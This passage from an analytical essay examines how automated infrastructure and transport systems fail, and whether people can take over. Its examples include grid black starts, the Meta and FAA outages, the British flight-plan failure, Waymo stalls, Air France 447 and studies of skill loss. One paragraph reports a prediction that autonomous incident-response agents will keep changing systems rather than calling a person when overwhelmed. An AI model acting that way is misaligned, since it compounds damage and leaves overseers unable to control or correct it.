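Restarting a failed system can be slow even when nothing has broken, as electricity grids show. Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. Grid operators therefore keep a few stations capable of a *black start*, which means starting without any outside supply. Many are hydroelectric, since a battery or small diesel generator can open the gates and falling water then turns the turbines.

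The first station then sends power along a line to a larger one, which uses it to start. Engineers reconnect customers in small blocks, because supply and demand must match at every moment and a small network cannot absorb a large jump in demand. If they connect too many customers at once, the frequency drops, protective equipment disconnects the generators, and the area loses power again. Refrigerators and heaters make this more likely, because after hours without power they all switch on together. Engineers build up several of these small networks separately and join them when their frequencies match.

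All this requires constant communication between crews, so the communication failures that Korkali and colleagues mention mattered in Italy. In an AI-run economy, the system that decides which block to reconnect next might be in a data centre that has also lost power. Emergency generators could run it for a while, but they would need diesel deliveries. Grid-wide blackouts are also so rare that a dispatch model would have few real restarts to learn from.

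### Meta's outage of October 2021

A circular dependency of this kind kept Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for hours on 4 October 2021. According to Facebook (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the capacity of the network that joins the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres, and the program that should have blocked it had a bug.

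A safety rule then made things worse. Facebook's address servers, which give other computers the company's internet addresses, are programmed to withdraw from the internet if they lose contact with the data centres. They all withdrew at once, although they still worked.

The engineers' repair tools relied on those addresses, so many of them stopped working. The separate emergency connection into the network was also down. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where locks and hardware designed to resist intruders slowed them. Employees could not log on to their internal communication tools either, according to news reports cited in Communications of the ACM.

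Once the network was back, Facebook could not safely turn everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers increased the load gradually, as they had practised in drills that took whole regions offline, but they had never rehearsed losing the entire network. The outage lasted nearly six hours according to Reuters, as cited in *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026), and more than seven according to the monitoring company ThousandEyes.

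Facebook's engineers got around this circular dependency by travelling to the machines, which they could do because the roads were open, the power was on and they could still buy petrol. In a wider failure, the people who knew how to repair the network might not have been able to reach it.

Automatic repair can get stuck in the same way. On 23 July 2026, a fault during maintenance cut off a Microsoft Azure region in the western United States. According to Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the automatic rollback system detected the problem and tried several times to undo it, but couldn't, because it needed the connection that had failed. Azure was probably the unnamed provider behind OpenAI's outage that day, since the date and the fault match.

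### When AI repairs the software it runs on

Engineers increasingly use AI to find and repair faults in computer services. Google's *AI in SRE* describes autonomous agents the company is developing for complex on-call work, which involves responding when a service fails. PagerDuty, which makes software for alerting engineers, describes an agent that runs pre-approved repairs and judges whether an incident needs a person. Amazon released a similar agent in March 2026. One early customer, Western Governors University, reported that investigating a disruption took 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours, according to Knaisoma, which cautions that companies select such results carefully.

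If these agents repair common faults quickly, there will be fewer long outages. They are less reliable at finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie describes using Claude models to respond to incidents at Anthropic. He finds them superhuman at reading logs but says they struggle to tell correlation from causation. In one case, according to a daily.dev summary of his talk, Claude mistook a broken cache, a store of temporary data, for a shortage of capacity. An engineer who believed that diagnosis would have added servers without fixing the cache.

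Palcuie asks Claude for help before he looks at a dashboard, but his job includes repairing Claude when it is down. This circular dependency is mild as long as engineers like him can still do the work themselves. Claude outages are not rare. Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast* reports that the availability of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, fell to "one nine" over 60 days, which means less than 99%, or more than 14 hours of downtime.

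The dependency would become more serious if AI also wrote most of the software. An engineer who wrote a program usually remembers roughly how it works and can start looking for a fault without help. If one AI wrote it and another has maintained it since, perhaps no human has ever read it closely. Engineers would then want an AI to explain the code when it was unavailable. They could turn to a rival company's model if it did not share the fault and already had access to the system.

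The AI might also keep working and make the failure worse. In Surfing Complexity, the engineer Lorin Hochstein predicts that companies will let AI agents respond to incidents without asking anyone, and that this will often succeed. He expects that the agents will eventually meet a problem too complex for them and keep trying to fix it instead of calling a person. The people who eventually step in will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, and they may have to counteract changes the agents are still making.

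Much simpler software already causes this kind of problem. During a GitHub outage in 2026, a bug in a popular code editor made it keep retrying failed requests. Traffic to one login service rose from its usual 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers could not repair the editor on millions of people's computers during the outage, so they blocked all its requests and then let them back in a few at a time.

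## What has happened when automated transport control stopped?

When the software that directs traffic fails, operators usually halt the traffic. A plane at its gate or a train at a platform can wait safely while engineers look for the fault. A state in which a system can remain without control and harm nobody is called a *safe stop*. Safe stops have protected passengers well in recent failures of air traffic control, but they have also stranded hundreds of thousands of them. The failures in this section were in ordinary software or networks, except for two incidents in which AI-controlled driverless taxis stalled.

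### The American ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, ordered every plane waiting to depart to stay on the ground. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001. The stop followed the replacement of one router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing old copper wire with optical fibre. The new router was supposed to link the older and newer parts of the network.

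FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes testimony by the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, who said that a technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, setting off a flood of messages that began on a backup copper line and spread across the network.

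Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, according to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radar and radio signals cut in and out at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct planes at high altitude.

The companies and officials disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new router, says nobody has asked it for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators the router was sound and L3Harris had set it up wrongly.

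These accounts can be reconciled. Technicians had installed the same kind of router at least 68 times without trouble, so incompatibility alone can't explain the flood. But one bad installation should not be able to disturb most of the country's control centres, and Bedford acknowledged a flaw in the network's design. Most likely, the network had a hidden weakness that only an unusual mistake would expose.

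The FAA had two kinds of backup, and neither worked. Each centre had backup lines, but they belonged to the same network and the flood reached them too. The FAA can also hand a troubled centre's planes to a neighbouring one, but Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, explains in WFTV's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* that this was impossible because the fault affected the whole network. In Boston 25 News' *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights*, the former FAA manager Michael McCormick calls it a "rolling outage", in which one centre recovers as another begins to fail. A manager who moved planes to a working centre could not know whether it would still be working ten minutes later.

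Less than two months earlier, a backup in New Jersey had failed after a much simpler accident. FOX 5 Atlanta's *What happened the last time the FAA grounded all departing flights* (2026) reports that one severed cable cut off both the main and the backup circuits of a regional radar facility. In November, the lines instead shared a network that could carry the fault between them.

### Two days to recover from four hours

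The FAA announced the ground stop at 3:54 pm Eastern time and traffic resumed at 8:15 pm, according to The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage* (2026). About 3,500 planes were already in the air and could not stop, so controllers brought them down using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. All landed safely. Medical, police and military flights continued.

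Pilots also had some protection that did not depend on the FAA's network. They could talk to nearby pilots by radio, and onboard equipment warned them of other aircraft. A control tower without a radio can signal to a pilot with a bright light. These methods are slow and limited, but they only had to work until the planes landed.

The disruption lasted much longer for passengers than for the network. Bedford said at a press conference that about 12,000 of the over 20,000 flights due to operate during the stop never did, according to Yancey-Bragg, Garrison and colleagues in *More than 10K flight delayed, cancelled Saturday after FAA ground stop*. He expected airlines to cancel up to 5,000 of the next day's 41,000 flights. The disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to Reuters figures in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas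 Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

Airlines expected to return to full schedules by the end of Sunday, about two days after a stop of less than four and a half hours. The delay lasted longer than the stop because flights depend on earlier flights. A plane that flies from Atlanta to Chicago in the afternoon may be due to leave for Denver that evening, with a crew that arrived from somewhere else. The stop left planes and crews in the wrong cities, and crews could work only limited hours. The same can happen in a chain of deliveries. If flour tankers stand still for an afternoon, some will be at the wrong mill the next morning.

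Duffy thought L3Harris could have shortened the stop by finding the router sooner. The network stabilised once the company blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Blocking the two sites was simple, but engineers first had to find them in a network of thousands while the trouble came and went at 17 centres.

WKNO's *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026) reports that the maker of the FAA's new AI planning tool said its product had nothing to do with the failure. Nobody has offered evidence to the contrary. But AI may have a larger part in the repairs. According to Scripps News' *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control*, government auditors warned in September 2026 that the FAA risked disruption because it had no master schedule for more than 11,000 upgrade projects. The FAA replied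 that it had too many projects to coordinate and was developing an AI tool to manage the schedules. If the tool works, the agency will depend on it for planning that it says its staff cannot do now.

The only other nationwide ground stop since 2001, in January 2023, lasted less than two hours. Contract workers had accidentally deleted files from the system that warns pilots of hazards, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Controllers could still see and talk to planes, but without this supporting service pilots might have taken off without knowing about a closed runway, so the FAA stopped departures nationwide.

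### Britain's flight-plan failure of August 2023

Britain's failure began with a single flight plan, which lists the points along a plane's route. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, an automatic system at NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control, received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The system was supposed to pick out the part of the route that crossed British airspace and pass it to controllers.

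The route included two places with the code DVL, Deauville in France and Devils Lake in North Dakota. When the software searched for the point where the plane would leave British airspace, it found the wrong DVL and could not process a route that appeared to leave Britain before entering it. NATS had designed the program to shut down rather than risk sending controllers wrong data. A backup computer then took over, read the same plan with the same software, and shut down too, so both had failed within about 20 seconds.

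The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before it received this one, so a long record without failures can be weak evidence of how a system will handle a rare input. The backup could protect NATS against a broken computer, but not against a flaw that both computers shared.

Shutting down was safe in the narrow sense that controllers never received a false route, but a safe shutdown can stop much more than the problem requires. The program could have set aside the one plan it could not process and continued with the rest. A clerk could then have handled the Paris flight by hand, and passengers might not have noticed.

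The final report of an independent review, which the Civil Aviation Authority published in November 2024, also describes a slow repair. The engineer on call was at home and could not fix the fault remotely. The engineer took about an hour and a half to reach the site, and restarting the system there did not work. Staff then had trouble verifying login details because of the way the system was built, and contacted the manufacturer only after more than four hours. The manufacturer's engineers recognised the problem, and the automatic system was working again that afternoon. NATS lifted its last restrictions in the evening.

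More than 700,000 passengers suffered cancellations or delays, by the review's estimate. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, and about 95,000 more waited at least three hours. Airlines cancelled over 1,500 flights on the day itself, and some passengers took several days to get home because there were few empty seats over the busy holiday weekend.

### How the queue grew

As a fallback, NATS staff could enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour. The automatic system handled several hundred an hour. Published figures vary, but 400 is reasonable for a busy period.

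If 400 plans arrive each hour and staff process 60, the queue grows by 340 an hour. After four hours, 1,360 plans are waiting. Even if no more arrived, the staff would need almost 23 hours to clear them. In general, a queue that starts empty has a length of

(*a* − *m*) × *t*

after *t* hours, where *a* is the number of plans that arrive per hour and *m* is the number that staff can process. To stop the queue from growing, airlines would have to cancel or postpone 85% of their flights. With 300 arrivals an hour the figure would be 80%, so the conclusion barely depends on the exact automatic rate.

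NATS also had a buffer, because controllers held about four hours of flight data that the system had already processed. The formula for the flour stock also applies here, with manual entry supplying 60/400, or 15%, of normal need. At full traffic, the stored data would last 4/(1 − 0.15), or about 4.7 hours. At half of normal traffic, the data would last 4/(0.5 − 0.15), or about 11.4 hours. NATS restricted traffic before the data ran out, which kept the planes in the air safe and moved the queue to the airport terminals.

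Restarting the automatic system doesn't clear the queue immediately. If it can process 400 plans an hour and 400 new ones keep arriving, the backlog stays at 1,360. It shrinks only when plans arrive more slowly than the system can process them. If new plans dropped to 100 an hour overnight, the backlog would clear in about four and a half hours. Flights are harder to catch up on than flight plans, because many people can't use a seat that becomes available two days late.

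These figures suggest that manual fallbacks elsewhere could also be too slow. Trained people were available to enter plans by hand, but sixty plans an hour was too few to keep the country's flights moving for an afternoon. A drill that tested only whether staff could enter a plan correctly would not have revealed this shortfall.

### Driverless taxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

Designers of driverless cars rely on the car's ability to stop safely by itself as one of the main protections. If the software cannot determine what the car should do, the car slows down, stops and sends a request for advice to a person at a remote centre. This works well when one car in a city needs help. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many of the city's traffic lights went dark at once.

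Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had trained its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the blackout. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm what their sensors had detected, and so many requests came at once that replies were late and cars stood waiting in the road. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

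The AI kept running, and its driving rule was sensible. The backup failed because it relied on people, and Waymo had only enough of them for an ordinary day. In an invented example, 500 cars each ask for help every 100 minutes and each request takes a worker half a minute, so two or three workers can handle them. If a blackout makes each car ask every 10 minutes, 25 workers are needed, and a smaller team will fall further behind for as long as the blackout lasts. The British flight plans queued for the same reason.

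A stopped driverless car can also cause others to need help. Suppose a street has two lanes in one direction and carries 900 cars an hour. If a stalled taxi blocks one lane and cuts the street's capacity to 600, the queue behind it grows by 300 cars an hour. A city block 150 metres long holds about 40 queued cars in two lanes, so it fills in eight minutes. The queue then blocks the cross street behind, where other driverless cars may need help. An ambulance caught in that traffic is delayed even if every taxi ahead of it stopped correctly.

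Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the need for human help, but it also removes a check by remote workers that the company originally thought worthwhile. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how often those workers were correcting real mistakes.

In spring 2026, driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu reportedly stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some with passengers inside. The cause, according to early reports, was a system failure. If so, this case is closer to a common-cause failure of AI-run transport than the one in San Francisco, where a power outage came first. The Wuhan reports are a much weaker source than the official review of the British failure, and it is unclear from them whether the fault was in the driving AI or the network around it.

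### Trains that needed a technician

Britain's railways had a smaller failure of this kind on 9 August 2019. After a lightning strike, two large power producers disconnected from the grid at almost the same time, and the grid's frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8. When it fell below 49, software that protected the trains' electrical equipment shut down about 60 electric trains of two related types in and around London.

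The frequency was back to normal in about five minutes. Drivers restarted about half of the trains, but the rest had newer software that locked them until a technician arrived with a laptop. The stopped trains blocked the lines for working trains, and some passengers sat on board for hours. Train companies cancelled or delayed well over a thousand services. Reports by the rail and energy regulators, published in January 2020, describe the technical cause and the disruption.

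The software update had removed a fallback, apparently without anyone realising how much it would matter. Sending a technician is reasonable when trains lock one at a time, but works poorly when 30 lock within seconds on crowded lines, because a few technicians have to reach them all through the disruption the trains are causing. Facebook's engineers faced a similar problem in 2021 when they had to travel to their data centres, although that failure had not blocked the roads.

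### Supplies that have no safe stop

Transport control therefore tends to fail without killing anyone. Engineers have spent decades making sure that a lost signal leads to a red light or a held departure, and the thousands of planes that landed in November 2026 are good evidence that this works. They would probably design an AI-run delivery network the same way. A driverless lorry that lost contact with its dispatcher would pull over, and a routing system that detected unreliable data would stop sending out vans.

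A short stop mainly delays passengers, but it can ruin some cargo. Hospitals use radioactive fluorine-18 in cancer scans, and it loses half its strength every 110 minutes. A dose held on the ground for the length of the American stop would have less than a fifth of its strength left. Bread and most medicines last longer, but people go on eating and taking their tablets while the lorries are parked. Stocks at the destination therefore shrink with every hour of a stop, even though everyone on the road is safe.

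A plane can wait safely at the gate, but supplies of water, food and medicine can't be stopped as safely. Stopping a pump may protect its motor, but pressure in the pipes then falls, taps run dry, and dirty groundwater can leak in through cracks. A pharmacy system that refuses every prescription it can't check prevents some dangerous errors but also leaves a diabetic without insulin. Stopping these services can protect equipment, but it endangers the people who depend on them, and the danger grows the longer the stoppage lasts.

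A plane already in the air is a better comparison. It can't stop in midair, so its designers give it several computers, controls that still work when some of those computers fail, and instruments that don't depend on the ground. American rules also require an airliner on a domestic flight to carry enough fuel to reach its destination and any required alternate airport, and then to fly for another 45 minutes. These measures are expensive, and they are enough only because the plane can land at any suitable runway within reach.

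A city's water supply has to keep running for as long as people live there. If its AI fails, the pumps need to continue at a reduced but useful level, perhaps on their last safe settings, until people or simpler software can take over. Choosing those settings is harder than choosing to stop the pumps, because a pump that runs on old instructions for a day could overfill one reservoir and empty another. Somebody has to decide in advance how long the old settings remain safe.

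## Can people take over when automatic control fails?

A pump that keeps running on its last safe settings gives people time to take over. They need the skill to do the job, enough staff, controls that work by hand, and written instructions and records for what nobody can remember. The scarcest of these four limits how much they can produce. Suppose a bakery without its AI has enough bakers for 60% of its normal output, hand switches on 80% of its ovens, and paper recipes for every loaf. If its one remaining planner can schedule only 20% of the usual work, the bakery can produce at most 20% of its normal output.

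When Britain's flight-plan system failed, the staff knew how to enter plans by hand, but there were too few of them. A staff shortage is easy to see in advance, but lost skill is harder to detect because people may not know they have lost it until they need it.

### Reliable machines and unpractised people

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She was thinking mainly of process plants, where operators keep quantities such as temperature and flow near their targets.

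An operator who has only watched for years loses the feel for how far to turn a control and when. She may overcorrect, making the process swing above and below its target, and then she can't easily tell whether the fault or her own corrections caused the swings. She also lacks a clear picture of what the plant is doing when she takes over. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, but an emergency may not allow that much time. The problem is also likely to be unusual, since the machine has already dealt with the easy cases.

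As automatic control becomes more reliable, operators get less practice at taking over. Suppose it fails once a year and five crews share the shifts equally. Each crew then faces a failure about once every five years. If engineers reduce failures to one every ten years, each crew faces one about every 50 years, and many operators will retire without seeing one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would not have.

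After the Three Mile Island accident, some managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove human operators from such systems, according to Strauch's 2017 tribute to Bainbridge's paper. But removing the operators would not remove human error, because people also design the machines. Strauch, who used to work at the US National Transportation Safety Board, considers the problems that Bainbridge described still unsolved.

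Her paper is an argument based on earlier experiments, and it does not estimate how often takeovers fail. She did not want people to take over in every case, and recommended an automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. She thought only an automatic response would be fast enough when a failure develops within seconds. If engineers could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

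### Four and a half minutes on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took almost two years to recover the flight recorders. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight in its 2012 final report.

At about 2:00 am universal time, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The plane was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, in slight turbulence. The copilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 hours of experience, while his colleague had 6,547. In the previous six months, the less experienced copilot had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, the parts of a flight that pilots most often fly by hand.

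At 2:10:05, the autopilot switched off, followed by the system that controls engine thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, and the computers had received conflicting speeds. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The engines and control surfaces still worked normally, but the crew had to fly by hand without reliable speed readings. The pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded briefly.

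Eleven seconds later, his colleague said that they had lost the speeds. Pilots have a written procedure for setting the nose angle and thrust when airspeed readings are unreliable, but neither man called for it. The pilot flying made large side-to-side stick movements and raised the nose to 11 degrees. When his colleague told him several times to descend, he lowered the nose somewhat, but the plane kept climbing. By 2:10:36, the left speed display was correct again.

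The stall warning returned at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but this pilot increased thrust and pulled the nose up. About 15 seconds later, all three speed displays agreed again. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

The captain came back at about 2:11:42, when the plane was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. Its measured speed then dropped so low that the computers rejected the readings of the wings' angle to the air, and the stall warning stopped although the plane was still stalled. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down about half a minute later, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which may have discouraged him from continuing. The recording ended at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off.

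The plane had enough pilots, working hand controls and a written procedure, so the decisive shortage was skill. The BEA found that neither copilot had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed, though both had practised for lost airspeed at lower altitude in a simulator the season before. The crash is weaker evidence of deskilling than people often assume, because the copilots may never have had the skill they needed. Many workers in an AI-run economy would be in the same position, because they would have started their jobs after the AI took over.

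Poor design made the task harder. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the measured speeds disagreed, and the stall warning stopped when the crew most needed it. Other crews had also failed to use the airspeed procedure after losing their speed readings, but had landed safely. Unprepared crews may therefore cope with a failure many times before one does not, and the earlier successes can hide the lack of preparation.

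In May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, reversing their 2023 acquittal. The presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that Air France was accused of, among other things, failing to train crews for iced-up speed sensors. Both companies said they would appeal. Chiou warns in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that labels such as "human performance" direct attention to operators and away from the organisations that put them in that position.

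### Which flying skills last

A single crash can't show how common such gaps are. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All had practised flying on basic instruments during early training, but only two still sometimes flew with all the automatic aids off.

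The pilots were rusty but could still control the plane by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases on autopilot and 15% without any flying aids, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking parts of the job. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that tracks the plane's position and works out what comes next, and asked the pilots to navigate with older radio beacons. Almost all could still operate the beacon equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

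The pilots also had to recognise faulty instruments after the experimenters secretly disabled the automatic warnings. When an altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but 12 followed it until the plane was more than 300 feet from its assigned altitude. In a test resembling Air France 447, all the airspeed displays gave the same wrong reading. Fifteen of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, which the Air France pilot had not done, but only five added thrust. Half solved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, while the rest had four to 13.

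A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar split. After four months without flying, pilots kept most of their well-learned hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of a flight. This matters for the bread chain because the AI would mostly do planning and diagnosis. After years of watching, a miller could probably still start the rollers but might struggle to plan a week's production.

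Casner and colleagues had no test results from before the pilots began using automation, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost. The sample was also small, at sixteen volunteers, and the other pilot had orders not to offer help. Earlier generations of pilots might have made some of the same errors. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, perhaps because they had lost the habit of following what the computer was doing. If so, keeping that habit might help preserve these skills, but poor navigators may simply be more easily distracted.

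### People who only watch

Before people can take over, they have to notice that something is wrong. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a motivated person can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. She therefore wanted automatic alarms, though someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it becomes too large.

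Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews experiments on whether people notice faults better when they run a system or when they watch it. Kessel and Wickens had volunteers follow a moving target with a joystick, or watch a machine do so, and report when the controls began to behave differently. Over several experiments, the active controllers noticed sooner and more accurately. Parasuraman, Molloy, Mouloua and Hilburn summarised another experiment, in which people looked after engine instruments while doing two other tasks. They detected 70% of engine faults when they ran the engine task by hand, but under 40% when they monitored a machine doing it. Pilots who monitored the machine detected under 60%.

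A study by Ephrath and Curry found the opposite. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated plane with different parts of the flying automated, and they missed faults only in the parts they were flying by hand. To explain this, William Rouse, an engineer who studied human control of machines, suggested that controlling a system helps people find faults when the controls give clues about the fault and they have attention to spare. Otherwise, the work of controlling leaves them less attention for finding faults.

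Other duties also matter when people monitor a system rather than operate it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected faults very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Few companies that buy AI to save labour would pay someone just to watch it. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* describes a common office arrangement in which AI agents do the work and a person monitors them and may step in. If that person has other duties, such as answering the telephone, the 40% figure may be more relevant.

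Some failures are also harder to notice than others. In a 1968 experiment that Gawron describes, pilots missed 39 of 216 cases in which the autopilot quietly stopped controlling the plane, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered the plane slowly off course. A caution light reduced the misses. An AI system that halted could likewise go unnoticed if its last orders looked reasonable and no alarm signaled that new ones had stopped arriving.

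Even a person who notices a failure immediately needs time to regain control. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars may need about 15 seconds to take back control and up to 40 to steady the car, during which a car on a motorway travels more than a kilometre. Operators of a grain mill have much more time, which is one reason to expect takeovers to go better there.

People may also lose less skill if a machine keeps them involved. Kerstholt and Passenier tested two diagnostic aids on 30 maritime students. Both gave the same advice, but one required students to enter readings themselves. The students made more wrong decisions with the fully automatic aid, according to Gawron. After the experimenters removed both aids, the students who had entered readings solved problems more methodically than the others.

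### Why flying is still safe

In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA warned that constant use of automatic systems does not maintain pilots' manual skills, and encouraged airlines to let crews fly by hand when conditions are suitable. It gave fuller advice in a 2022 circular on managing a plane's flight path. Airlines do not have to follow this guidance, but since 2019 American rules have required simulator training in full stalls and unreliable airspeed, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle. A government audit in 2016 found that the FAA lacked an adequate way to check how well airline pilots monitored automation and flew by hand.

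Flying has become safer despite these gaps. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. Airlines had one accident of any kind for every 456,000 flights from 2011 to 2015, and one for every 810,000 from 2020 to 2024. Airbus also reports fewer fatal accidents per flight among airliners whose computers keep the plane within safe limits than among the previous generation. Automation has probably prevented many more crashes than pilots' loss of skill has caused.

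Airlines can depend on automation safely partly because a failure rarely leaves the pilots unable to control the plane. The A330 has five flight-control computers of two different designs, so a fault in one design should not disable them all. Its three speed sensors were less protected against a shared failure, because ice could block them all. After they failed, the computers stopped performing the functions that needed reliable speed readings but still moved the control surfaces in response to the pilots' commands.

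Regulators also examine the design before the plane carries passengers. A failure that could destroy a large airliner must be expected to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. That is about 114,000 years, which is too long to test, so manufacturers instead have to show how each part could fail and trace the software's behaviour back to written requirements. This is much harder for a learned model, which has no written rule for each decision.

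Certification can also fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not described the software in its pilots' manuals before the first crash, so the pilots on that flight, who had plenty of flying experience, had no written explanation of what was happening to their plane.

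The third protection is recurrent training. Airline pilots return to the simulator every six to twelve months, where an examiner can fail them. Nuclear plant operators have similar requirements, and American high-voltage grid controllers need a certificate and continuing training. These industries already have much of what relying on AI safely would require, but their training does not yet cover the loss of an AI system that makes most of the decisions.

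Most of the bread chain lacks such protection. A water company usually has spare pumps and licensed operators, and a bank has duplicate computers and tests its recovery plans. But a food wholesaler needs no regulator's approval for its ordering software, and the planner who takes over when it fails needs no licence or simulator test. The same is true of farmers and bakers. If AI takes over their planning, we can infer little from aviation's safety record about how well they would manage without the AI.

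### Doctors and programmers who got used to AI

Autopilots are not learning systems, so aviation can't show directly whether using AI erodes people's skills. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Once the centres had the AI, the doctors used it for some colonoscopies but not for others.

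The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points is hard to explain by chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

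However, the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the centres could have caused the fall. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, for example, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI arrived, although trials usually show that such systems increase detection. Deskilling alone does not explain this well. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. The study is therefore a reason to run a controlled trial, but weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose.

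Even if deskilling caused the whole fall, the doctors still found adenomas at nearly four-fifths of their earlier rate. That would be a serious loss for the patients whose growths they missed, but the doctors could still do much of the work. Three months is also very short, since an AI-run economy might develop over decades.

Other recent experiments tested whether AI stops people from learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest in finding faults, the skill programmers would need if the AI failed. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write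 the code.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students who had none, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

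Because these experiments assigned people to groups at random, they are stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, though only for short periods of learning. Together with the pilots' results, they suggest that how well the first generation to use AI can take over from it may not predict how well the second can. Someone who once planned a bakery's production may need only a few weeks of practice to recover the skill, but someone who has always left it to an AI would have to learn from the beginning.

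### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

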